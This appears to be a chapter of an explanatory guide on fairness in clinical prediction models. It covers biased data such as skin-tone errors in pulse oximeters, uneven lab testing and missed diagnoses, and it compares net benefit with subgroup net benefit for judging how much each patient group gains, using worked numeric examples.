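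Benefit is also harder to check than risk. To test a prediction that 20% of a group will die within a year, a hospital can wait a year and count the deaths. But nobody can observe how long the same person lives both with and without a transplant, so researchers must estimate one of the two survival times from other patients. If those patients were healthier, or doctors chose them for reasons missing from the records, the estimated benefit will be wrong, perhaps by more in one group than another.

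A clinic can use accurate estimates and still favour people whom its service already suits. In Ana's town, the diabetes programme met on weekday mornings and prevented fewer cases among southern patients, more of whom were at work. If the clinic ranked people with the same risk by how much they would benefit, it would offer places to northern patients first. Its estimates of benefit would be accurate for both sides of town, but only because it had chosen to hold the class on weekday mornings.

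## How does unequal data quality distort predictions and the tests of them?

The care-management algorithm used accurate cost records, and the harm came from what its developers chose to predict. Often, though, the records themselves are worse for one group. A dataset may include too few members of the group, or readings from an instrument that works less well on them. Doctors may have ordered fewer tests for them or missed more of their illnesses. Any of these problems can distort a model's predictions. Missed illnesses can also distort evaluations of the model, because researchers usually compare its predictions with the same records.

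### Too few patients from a group

In *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues analysed 690 of the scores and rules on MDCalc, a medical website popular with doctors. Half of the instruments came from studies of 853 patients or fewer. The participants were 73% White and 55% male. Men outnumbered women in the studies behind 242 of 374 instruments (65%). Another 25 came from studies of only one sex, which is appropriate for an ovarian cancer instrument but not for a depression scale.

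Obra and colleagues compared these figures with the US population, but acknowledged that different instruments suit different populations. Some of the excess of men may be because men get the diseases more often. The figures also don't measure how much harm the imbalance does, which depends on whether the same patient characteristics predict the same risk in each group.

Suppose 40% of northern patients with a certain symptom have a disease, but only 20% of southern patients with that symptom do. A model that doesn't use location as an input will give everyone with the symptom the average risk in its data. If 900 of the 1,000 patients with the symptom come from the north, that average is 38%, which is two points too low for the north and 18 points too high for the south. Balancing the data, with 500 patients from each region, would lower the average to 30%. This would make the prediction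 more accurate for the south but less accurate for the north, since it would be ten points too high for the south and ten points too low for the north.

To be accurate for both sides of town, the model needs data on where patients live or, better, on whatever makes the symptom less serious in the south. Even then, it has only 100 southern patients to learn from, and the 95% confidence interval around their 20% risk runs from about 13% to 29%. But if the symptom carried a 40% risk on both sides of town, the model could be accurate for the south without any southern patients in its data.

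Developers may not know which of these situations they are in. The Kruis Score, which helps diagnose irritable bowel syndrome, came from a study with more women than men. This imbalance matches Western countries, where the condition is more common in women, but Obra and colleagues note that in Asia the condition is equally common in both sexes.

### Oximeters that read too high

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light. During the Covid-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service gave people oximeters to use at home. It advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower.

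In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeters on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They compared each reading with an arterial blood sample taken at the same time, and measured skin colour with an optical instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

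This small difference had large effects. When the true level was 92% or lower, a reading above 94% would have wrongly reassured someone at home. Depending on the device, this happened with 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin because the devices read too low at high oxygen levels, so the upward shift made readings for dark skin more accurate.

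A little arithmetic shows how one point can matter so much. Suppose that, for patients with a true level of 92%, readings are correct on average but have a standard deviation of two points. About 16% of them will be above 94%. If every reading is one point higher, the share almost doubles, to 31%. But manufacturers judge oximeters by their root mean square error, which combines the average error with the scatter around it:

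root mean square error = √(average error² + standard deviation²).

In the example, this measure rises only from 2.0 to 2.2. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern in it across skin tones. This is the only performance measure in the current international standard, which requires tests on just ten people and has no requirement about skin colour.

The results may not apply exactly to people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the bias worse. The study also didn't test the larger oximeters that hospitals use.

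The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in February 2021 that skin pigmentation could affect pulse oximeter readings, but it did not issue its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), until almost four years later. The guidance would not be binding even in its final form. It recommends tests on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones, and a limit on how much the average error varies across skin tones. Martin and colleagues think the limit may be too loose. It would allow a difference of 1.5 points, near the top of the range they found.

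The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without major changes. But in October 2026, the final guidance was only a second-tier priority for the coming year, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Britain does not require compliance with the international standard, but its regulator now asks companies applying for approval of a new device to describe how they will address bias (Clinical Services Journal, *New action to tackle ethnic and other biases in medical devices*).

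*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, points out that the error matters for every model that uses oxygen saturation as an input. If two patients both have a true saturation of 90% but one has a reading of 92%, the model will usually predict a lower risk for that patient.

### Why subtracting the average error is not enough

Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, tested whether subtracting the excess could correct oximeters that read too high for one group. They used 218,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood samples from American intensive care units. Readings were too high by an average of 2.6 points for Black patients and 1.6 points for White patients. Subtracting a fixed amount would not reduce the scatter in the readings, which was also greater for Black patients, with errors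 of more than ten points in 8.1% of pairs, compared with 4.9% for White patients.

Patwari and colleagues then used the readings to detect hypoxaemia, or dangerously low blood oxygen, which they defined as a true level below 88%.

| Group and alarm threshold | Cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| White patients, below 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black patients, below 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black patients, below 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

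Raising the threshold for Black patients by two points nearly equalizes detection between Black and White patients, but false alarms are then 60% more common. No pair of thresholds equalizes both detection and false-alarm rates, because changing a threshold corrects for the average error but does not reduce the scatter. For Asian patients, a one-point correction would make both rates roughly equal to those for White patients, although the data were sparse.

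Some of the scatter may come from using race in place of skin colour. People recorded as Black have a wide range of skin tones, so the same correction will be too large for some and too small for others. A correction based on measured skin colour might do better, but the hospital records did not include that measurement. Melanin may also weaken the light signal and make each reading noisier, and no adjustment after the reading could remove that noise.

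### When doctors test some patients more than others

Even if a test is accurate, a model can't use its result when nobody ordered it. Lactate builds up in the blood of people with severe infections, and a high level is a warning sign in sepsis. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) examined how often doctors measured lactate in 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital.

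After adjustment for severity of illness and other factors, Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of getting a lactate test on the first day. Pradhan and colleagues found no clear differences for Hispanic or Asian patients, or for people with limited English. Women had 6% fewer tests during their stay than men, and privately insured patients had 7% more than others. The researchers say such small differences may not matter clinically. The study may understate differences in who gets tested at all, because they excluded 4,034 stays without lactate data.

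The effect of uneven testing also depends on how developers handle missing results. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 107 risk models built on electronic health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data. Developers commonly fill in a normal value, assuming that doctors would have ordered the test if they had been worried.

Suppose the north and south of a town each have 200 patients with sepsis. On each side, 100 have high lactate, of whom 40% die, and 100 have normal lactate, of whom 10% die. Doctors measure lactate in every patient from the north but only in a random half of those from the south. The model's developers record every untested patient's lactate as normal.

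| Lactate in the data | Patients (deaths), north | Patients (deaths), south | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 (40) | 50 (20) | 40% |
| Normal | 100 (10) | 150 (30) | 16% |

The model gives everyone in the bottom row a risk of 16%. This is too high for the north, where 10% of these patients die, and too low for the south, where 20% do. The error is largest for the 50 southern patients whose high lactate nobody measured, 40% of whom die.

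The developers could instead record "not tested" as a separate category. The model would then give untested patients a risk of 25%, which is correct on average, and its predictions would be calibrated on both sides of town. But the AUROC would be 0.70 in the north and 0.65 in the south. The model still couldn't distinguish untested patients with high lactate from the others, and only more testing would change that. Doctors also rarely choose whom to test at random. If they skip the test for patients who look well, a missing result is a sign of lower risk, and it may be a stronger sign in one group than in another.

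### Illnesses that never reach the records

Uneven testing does more harm when the test also defines the outcome. Developers often count patients as having a serious infection only if a test confirmed it, and label everyone without a test as healthy. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at two American teaching hospitals, matching the visits by age, sex, main complaint and urgency.

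At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures in 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits. If infections were equally common in both groups and cultures were equally likely to detect them, the records would contain about 8% fewer infections for Black patients. Doctors ordered troponin, a blood test for heart damage, more often for Black patients (19.3% of visits) than for White patients (17.2%). Both differences were similar at the Michigan hospital. The study's data cannot establish the causes, and some of the differences may reflect real differences in need that the matching did not capture.

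A faulty instrument can also distort the recorded outcome. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing, or breathe too shallowly, during sleep. Clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows a large enough fall in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports an analysis of two large American cohorts. The share of airflow disturbances that met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black participants than in White participants in one cohort, and 20% lower in the other.

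Scoring by changes in heart rate showed no comparable gap. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, but the oxygen scores showed no significant association. This makes it less likely that Black participants had milder disease. A model trained to predict the oxygen-based diagnosis would learn to give them lower risks, even if oxygen were not among its inputs. Azarbarzin argues for more accurate measurement, not separate diagnostic thresholds by race.

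Sometimes researchers learn the outcome only by contacting patients later. Obra and colleagues found that 177 of the 690 instruments relied on follow-up, and 70 of these required a phone call or visit for at least some patients. People without a phone, transport or a shared language are harder to reach. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which doctors use to decide who needs a scan after a head injury, excluded patients they could not contact. Experts who label data can also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the dermatologists who label images for skin disease models perform less well on darker skin.

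### How label error can hide itself

When a diagnosis is missing from the training data, it is usually missing from the test data too. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 20% of each group have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed every case in group A but only half of the cases in group B, at every level of risk. Developers train a model on these diagnoses. The model can tell the groups apart because its inputs include either race or variables that predict race, such as address. A clinic acts on predicted risks of 20% or above.

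| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of 200 / 300 / 500 patients | 50% / 20% / 8% | 50% / 20% / 8% |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with a diagnosis | 200 | 100 |
| Predicted risk of the same patients | 50% / 20% / 8% | 25% / 10% / 4% |
| Share of the same patients with a diagnosis | 50% / 20% / 8% | 25% / 10% / 4% |
| Patients flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
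| Positive predictive value, from the records | 32% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value, in truth | 32% | 50% |

As in the earlier example of undiagnosed disease, the model passes a calibration check against the diagnoses, although it predicts only half of group B's true risk. The clinic fails to flag 300 people in group B with a true risk of 20%, of whom 60 have the disease.

Other measures don't reveal the cause. The gap in sensitivity is real, and an auditor would see it in the records. But a correct model also produces such a gap when one group has less disease, as group B seems to in the records. Positive predictive value is misleading because flags are more reliable in group B than in group A but look less reliable in the records. This might tempt the clinic to flag even fewer people in group B.

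If the model had no information that distinguished the groups, it would predict the average of their recorded risks. Patients with a true risk of 50% would get a prediction of 37.5% in both groups. Only 25% of these patients in group B would have a recorded diagnosis, so the model would appear to overestimate their risk even though it underestimates it. An auditor who recalibrated the model for each group would cut group B's predictions from 37.5% to 25%, moving them further from the true risk of 50%.

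The underlying problem is that the records contain only a product. If doctors diagnose a share d of a group's cases and make no false diagnoses, then

recorded risk = d × true risk.

A recorded risk of 10% could mean a true risk of 10% with every case diagnosed, or a true risk of 20% with half the cases missed. It is impossible to tell which by comparing predictions with recorded diagnoses. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how uneven testing affects a model's performance by race without knowing the true diagnoses.

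An audit of prediction equity is therefore only as reliable as its outcome data, and a hospital that doubts those data needs information from outside the records. In the example, it could test 200 randomly chosen undiagnosed people in each group, and would expect to find about 22 cases in group B and none in group A. The test must work equally well in both groups, which rules out using an oximeter to test for sleep apnoea.

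Errors in recording patients' groups can also hide differences between those groups. Many health systems lack reliable data on race and ethnicity, and researchers often fill the gaps with estimates. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that doing so can produce misleading measures of algorithmic bias. Suppose two groups have the same number of patients with a disease, and a model's sensitivity is 80% in one group and 60% in the other. If the records put a random 10% of these patients from each group into the other, the measured sensitivities will be 78% and 62%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 16.

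### Good data and unequal predictions

Some groups' outcomes are harder to predict than others', so better data would not make every model equally accurate for everyone. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the records of 212,140 patients to train a model to predict, at admission, which patients would die in hospital.

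| Age | Patients | Approximate deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 170 | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 290 | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 520 | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 950 | 0.82 |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 1,120 | 0.79 |
| 75–89 | 35,206 | 1,440 | 0.73 |

The model might have done poorly on the youngest patients because it had too few deaths to learn from, and their AUROC is also very uncertain. A lack of deaths can't explain the result for the oldest patients, who had more deaths than any other age group. Perhaps so many of them were seriously ill on arrival that the records did little to distinguish those who would die. The AUROC also differed by sex, at 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, although the data included more than 90,000 men.

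The same study shows that a small group does not always get worse predictions. Only 4% of the patients were Black, but the AUROC was 0.82 for them and 0.80 for White patients, who made up more than half of the data. Calibration was poorer for Black patients, with an average error of 0.65 percentage points compared with 0.27 for all patients. The review *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers developed a neural network to detect weak pumping of the heart using data from only non-Hispanic White patients. The network performed consistently across racial and ethnic groups in separate test data. The researchers still recommended diverse data for new models, since they could not have known that the network would work for other groups without testing it on them.

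Equal data quality doesn't guarantee decision equity either. In the earlier treatment-threshold example, the model predicted every patient's true risk correctly, but doctors still treated 20% of one group and 80% of the other.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can try to help a badly served group by changing how they train a model. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error over all patients, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Pfohl and colleagues compared this with several alternatives:

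- They trained a separate model for each group.
- They gave each group an equal share of every batch of training data.
- They chose, from many candidate models, the one that did best for its worst-served group.
- They used distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight during training to the groups for whom the model is doing worst.

The researchers tried these methods on five prediction tasks, covering deaths, long stays and readmissions, with groups defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The methods rarely beat ordinary training on all the data, even for the worst-served group. In the model that predicted deaths, equal batches cut the average calibration error for Black patients by about half. Separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. But distributionally robust optimization for age groups often made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

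Giving a group extra weight makes errors on that group count more in training, but it doesn't add information about the group. If the inputs don't distinguish the older patients who will die from those who will survive, extra weight won't help. Separate models have the further disadvantage that each learns from fewer patients. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on ordinary training may require better data, either more patients from the group or less noise in the prediction problem. More patients would help most where the problem is too few of them, as it may be for people under 30. For the oldest patients, more informative measurements would probably help more.

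Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), specialists in prediction models, give similar advice in their review *From bedside to bench*. They say that developers could consider separate models when a general one may fail a group, but only case by case. They warn that smaller samples make the predictions less certain, that the data may represent some groups less well than others, and that the new models could widen health inequalities. The review does not repeat Pfohl and colleagues' experiments, so it supports their caution about separate models but says little about the other methods.

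### Correcting for a defect that developers know about

When developers know that an input is less reliable for one group, they can let the model give it less weight for that group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines this for bowel cancer, using data on 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease is a known risk factor, but doctors often know less about the family histories of Black patients.

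Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more often did not know (7.2% compared with 4.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop bowel cancer within ten years. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants but 0.98 times the odds among Black participants, so it was almost useless for predicting cancer in Black participants.

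Zink and colleagues then built two models with the same inputs, such as age, smoking and earlier screening, except that one also used race. In the race-unaware model, family history had to have the same weight for everyone, and it multiplied the predicted odds by 1.26. In the race-aware model, it multiplied them by 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The race-aware model also predicted odds 1.38 times as high for Black participants without a known family history as for similar White participants.

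The race-unaware model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The race-aware model was better calibrated for both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-aware model, compared with 66.1% under the race-unaware model. A clinic that offered screening to that half would reach more Black patients with the race-aware model.

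The AUROC for Black participants rose only slightly, from 0.608 to 0.611. The adjustment corrected the average risk for the group but couldn't recover the missing family histories. A Black patient who never learned that their mother had bowel cancer still gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient with no such history.

Missing histories probably don't explain the whole difference. If 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, with the same 1.74 times the odds of cancer, and 2.5% had one but did not report it, the measured odds ratio would still be about 1.7, because those 2.5% would be a tiny part of the group without a known history. If half of the reported histories were also wrong, perhaps because a relative had a different cancer, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute, and they found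 similar results when they coded the answers differently and added income, education and insurance. The cause matters less for prediction than the model's ability to learn from the data how strongly the answer predicts cancer in each group.

Zink and colleagues, who combined surveys, cancer registries and death records to find cases, warn that race adjustment may fail when a model learns from a biased outcome. Suppose the true odds of cancer for Black participants without a known family history were 1.38 times those of similar White participants, but a third of the Black participants' cancers were missing from the records. The same method would have estimated a ratio of about 0.92, and the adjustment would have lowered Black participants' scores instead of raising them.

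## How can the benefit to each group be measured?

The race-aware bowel cancer model would send more Black patients for screening, but its calibration and AUROC don't show how much they would benefit. Measuring the benefit requires putting a value on each possible result: finding a cancer, missing one, screening a healthy person or not screening a healthy person. Net benefit is the usual way to combine these values. It works well for comparing models within one group of patients but badly for comparing groups.

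### Four outcomes and one threshold

Suppose the diabetes clinic rates how well patients' next ten years go, from 0 to 100. Economists call such ratings utilities.

| | Would develop diabetes without the programme | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a place | a = 78 | b = 98 |
| Gets no place | c = 70 | d = 100 |

A place is worth 8 points (a − c) on average to someone heading for diabetes, and costs anyone else 2 points (d − b) in time and trouble. A patient with risk t does equally well with or without a place when

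a × t + b × (1 − t) = c × t + d × (1 − t).

Rearranging gives

(1 − t)/t = (a − c)/(d − b).

The right-hand side is 8/2 = 4, so t is 20%, the clinic's threshold. A patient at 20% risk can expect 94 points with or without a place on the programme. A place raises the expected score by one point at 30% risk and lowers it by one point at 10%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so a programme that gave some people 16 points and took 4 points from others would have the same threshold.

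To get the average utility of all N patients, multiply each rating by the number of patients it applies to. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and p for the base rate, the sum simplifies to

average utility = d − (d − c) × p + (a − c) × net benefit,

net benefit = (TP − t/(1 − t) × FP)/N.

The clinic's model produced 160 true positives and 160 false positives among 1,000 patients. A 20% threshold corresponds to odds of 0.25, so the net benefit is (160 − 0.25 × 160)/1,000 = 0.12. That is as good as finding 120 future cases per 1,000 patients with no false positives. If the clinic offered nobody a place, the average utility would be 94. With the model, it is 94 + 8 × 0.12 = 94.96.

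Researchers often plot net benefit against a range of thresholds in a graph called a decision curve. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, warn against choosing the threshold where the curve is highest. The data behind the curve contain predicted risks and outcomes but not how much the treatment helps or harms, so someone has to choose the threshold on other grounds before reading the net benefit off the curve.

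Kerr and colleagues also explain why poor calibration lowers net benefit. Suppose the right threshold for treatment is 6%, but a model doubles everyone's risk. Patients with scores between 6% and 12% have true risks between 3% and 6%, so doctors will treat them even though treatment is expected to do them more harm than good.

### Why doing nothing scores zero

Net benefit measures the improvement over treating nobody, so treating nobody scores zero in every group, however common the disease is. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, 6.2% of Asian participants and 2.0% of White participants developed type 2 diabetes within five years. A health service that treated nobody would have a net benefit of zero for both groups, even though the Asian participants were about three times as likely to develop the disease.

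Comparing net benefits between groups can mislead even when the model is good. The highest possible net benefit equals a group's base rate, which a model reaches by flagging every case and nobody else. A perfect model would therefore score 0.062 for Asian participants and 0.020 for White participants, and so appear to favour the Asian group. But if the programme prevented 58% of cases, 2.6% of Asian participants would still develop diabetes, compared with 0.8% of White participants.

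Kerr and colleagues prefer to divide net benefit by the base rate, which makes the best possible score 1 in every group. The resulting score is easier to interpret, but treating nobody still scores zero. They abbreviate their measure to sNB, which is also the usual abbreviation for subgroup net benefit, a quite different measure.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues proposed subgroup net benefit in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. Earlier work on fairness, such as *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* by Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), used ordinary net benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues see that work as a way to get the best predictions within each group, not to compare the benefit across groups.

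Their solution is to keep the part of the average utility that depends on the base rate. If a healthy person left alone counts as 1 and an untreated person with the condition counts as 0, the formula for average utility becomes

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit, where λ = (a − c)/(d − c).

The term 1 − p is the group's baseline before anyone uses a model. λ is the share of the condition's harm that treatment removes, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. At the diabetes clinic, λ is 8/30, or about 0.27, and the subgroup net benefit is 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.12, or about 0.83.

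Few clinics have ratings like these, so Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimate λ from trials as the relative reduction in a bad outcome. If lung cancer killed 50 of every 100 patients diagnosed late and 40 of every 100 diagnosed by screening, λ would be 0.2. This assumes that treatment reduces the condition's other harms in the same proportion as deaths.

The subgroup net benefit of a whole population is the average of its groups' values, weighted by group size. So if there are enough places for everyone who should have one, a planner who chooses the best model for each group separately will do the most for both the worst-off group and the whole population.

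### A diabetes model that narrowed the gap

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on 477,558 UK Biobank participants aged 40 to 70. Their model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people to a diet and exercise programme. They set the threshold at 15% and λ at 0.58, the reduction in diabetes in a well-known trial of such a programme. The values below are per 10,000 people, for a model that used ethnicity as an input.

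| Group | Developed diabetes | Subgroup net benefit if nobody gets a place | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group benefited, and the gap between White and Asian participants narrowed by 48, from 421 to 373 (95% confidence interval for the change, 32 to 66). Yet the model did not have prediction equity. In the Asian, Black and other groups, it overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones. It still benefited those groups more, largely because they had more diabetes to prevent.

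A perfect model would have gained about 360 per 10,000 for Asian participants and 115 per 10,000 for White participants. This model achieved only roughly 15% and 6% of those gains, respectively.

Without ethnicity in the model, Asian participants would have lost 32 of their 55 points of net benefit, because the model then underestimated their risk. A calibration check had already revealed the underestimate, and subgroup net benefit measured how much it would harm patients.

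The result depends on the records being equally good for everyone, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in measurement. If doctors had missed half of the diabetes cases among Asian participants, the group's starting value would have appeared as about 9,690 instead of 9,380, slightly better than the "other" group's. The measure can therefore understate the needs of people who get the worst care.

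The calculation also uses one value of λ for everyone. If the classes met on weekday mornings and worked half as well for Asian participants, that group's gain at the same threshold would be about 27 instead of 55. The formula allows a separate λ and threshold for each group, but using them requires measuring how well the treatment works in each group.

### Lung scans under a cap

For lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues divided 480,488 participants into fifths by the deprivation of the area where they lived. They used a threshold of 1.5% and a λ of 0.20, based on the reduction in lung cancer deaths from screening. Without screening, subgroup net benefit was 9,975 per 10,000 in the least deprived fifth and 9,933 in the most deprived. Screening by predicted risk narrowed this gap from 42 to 38. The most deprived fifth gained the most, at 5.0 per 10,000. Including deprivation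 as an input to the model made no real difference.

The models selected just under 5% of people for a scan. If there were only enough scans for 3% or 1%, the groups' interests would conflict, as in the argument over decision rates. Raising everyone's threshold equally would produce the most total benefit. Keeping a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth would give them more of the scans and leave fewer for everyone else.

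Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried thresholds from 1.5% to 10% and looked for combinations that no other combination beat on both total benefit and benefit to the most deprived fifth. These combinations form a Pareto front. Its two ends are the combination with the highest total benefit and the one with the highest benefit to the most deprived fifth. The table compares them per 10,000 people. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the most deprived group is a fifth of the population.

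| Scans available for | Gain to the most deprived fifth | Loss averaged over everyone | Loss to the other four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of people | 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1% of people | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The study describes the loss in overall benefit as very small, and it is small when averaged over everyone. But out of 100,000 people with a 3% cap, the 20,000 most deprived would gain about 8 units of benefit in total, while the other 80,000 would lose about 16. A planner should make the full change only if a unit of benefit to the most deprived is worth at least twice as much as a unit to anyone else. With a 1% cap, it would have to be worth slightly more than twice as much.

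A smaller shift is easier to defend, because the first scans moved are taken from people just above the cut-off and given to people just below it, who would benefit almost as much. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also point out that a health service could pay for more scans instead. At the 1.5% threshold, it would need to scan only about 5% of people to avoid the conflict altogether.

### When finding a case is worth more in one group

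Average net benefit can rise while average utility (the average rating of quality of life) falls. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two invented groups of 100,000 people, half of whom have a disease.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and treated (a) | 94 | 79 |
| Healthy and treated (b) | 96 | 97 |
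| Ill and untreated (c) | 34 | 34 |
| Healthy and untreated (d) | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit of treating an ill person (a − c) | 60 | 45 |
| Harm of treating a healthy person (d − b) | 4 | 3 |
| Best threshold | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Ill people the model flags | 45,000 of 50,000 | 49,000 of 50,000 |
| Healthy people the model flags | 1,000 of 50,000 | 1,000 of 50,000 |

In both groups, the benefit of treating a case is 15 times the harm of treating someone unnecessarily, so both have the same treatment threshold, a risk of 1/16. Because this threshold is so low, the main alternative to using the model is to treat everyone.

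| | Net benefit, model / treat everyone | Average utility, model / treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.4493 / 0.4667 | 93.96 / 95.00 |
| Group 2 | 0.4893 / 0.4667 | 89.02 / 88.00 |
| Both | 0.4693 / 0.4667 | 91.49 / 91.50 |

Across the whole population, net benefit is higher with the model, but utility is very slightly higher when everyone is treated (183 versus 182.98, which Wang and colleagues calculate by adding the two groups' averages). Compared with treating everyone, the model harms group 1 overall. It misses 5,000 ill people, who lose 60 points of utility each, and spares 49,000 healthy people a treatment that would have lowered their utility by 4 points each, for a net loss of 104,000 points. In group 2, it misses only 1,000 ill people, who lose 45 points each, and spares 49,000 healthy people a loss of 3 points each, for a net gain of 102,000 points.

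The two measures disagree because net benefit counts a case found in either group as one unit, although finding one is worth 60 points in group 1 and 45 in group 2. Wang and colleagues compare this to adding up money from different months. A wine importer who loses $240,000 in March and makes $250,000 in June is $10,000 ahead. But if the price of gold rises from $92 to $108 a gram between those months, the loss was worth about 2,600 grams of gold and the profit only about 2,300.

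They argue that subgroup net benefit has the same weakness, because its unit is the difference between being healthy and having the untreated disease (d − c). If that difference is larger in one group, perhaps because its members have less support when they fall ill, a unit is worth more in that group. This is true, but in their own example d − c is 66 in both groups. With a λ of 0.91 for group 1 and 0.68 for group 2, subgroup net benefit also favours treating everyone. With one λ for both groups, as in the UK Biobank models, it would favour the prediction model.

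Ordinary net benefit and utility can rank two models differently only if one model does better than the other in one group and worse in another, and the value of a detected case differs enough between the groups. For two groups of equal size, the critical ratio of these values is the model's gain in net benefit in one group divided by its loss in the other. In the example, the critical ratio is 0.0227/0.0173, or 1.31. The actual ratio is 60 to 45, or 1.33, so the conclusion only just reverses.

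Wang and colleagues also used real figures for SCORE2, a European score that predicts the risk of a first cardiovascular event within ten years. They compared giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a risk above 3% with giving them to everyone. Using the score raised net benefit by 0.00345 in women and lowered it by 0.00160 in men, so the critical ratio was 2.16. In trials, the drugs prevented 28% of major events in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87. Because this is below the critical ratio, using the score was better by both net benefit and utility. If the drugs had prevented only 12% of events in women, using the score would have been better by net benefit but worse by utility. Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold to illustrate a case where the score raises net benefit in one group and lowers it in the other, and don't offer the result as medical advice.

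They think poor calibration may explain the loss in men, since a well-calibrated model should do no worse than treating everyone or treating nobody. Their hypothetical model is also poorly calibrated. Of the 54,000 people in group 1 whom it doesn't flag, 5,000 (9.3%) are ill. That is well above the 6.25% threshold, so all 54,000 should be treated. Recalibrating the model for each group would remove the conflict, but a hospital that buys a model may not have the data to do this.

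### Splitting the data into small groups

Benefit, like sensitivity, is hard to estimate in small groups. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 letter in which Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg argued that researchers should start with the whole population and draw different conclusions for different groups only with compelling evidence.

Flagging patients does more good than harm only if the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above the threshold. Suppose a model with a 15% threshold flags 20 people in a small group, and five of them (25%) develop diabetes. The model seems to help, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 47%, so the hospital can't rule out that the model harms the group. Even UK Biobank had only 640 Asian participants and 320 Black participants who developed diabetes.

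Pooling everyone can also hide the fact that different groups need different models. Kerr and colleagues describe two models with almost identical decision curves for a population made up of two groups, whose thresholds are 40% and 60%. One model has a net benefit of 0.202 in the first group and 0.140 in the second, while the other model has 0.143 in the first group and 0.191 in the second.

Statistical significance may also be the wrong test. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that someone who has to decide now should choose the option with the highest expected utility. By that reasoning, the hospital with five cases among 20 flagged patients should keep using the model for the group while it collects more data, unless it has other reasons to expect harm. *Addressing Subgroup Specific Treatment Effects to Avoid Inefficient Care*, a study of decisions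 about which treatments to fund, found that waiting for significance meant ignoring subgroups in all but the largest samples. Where groups are known to differ, it recommends using all available evidence about the differences.

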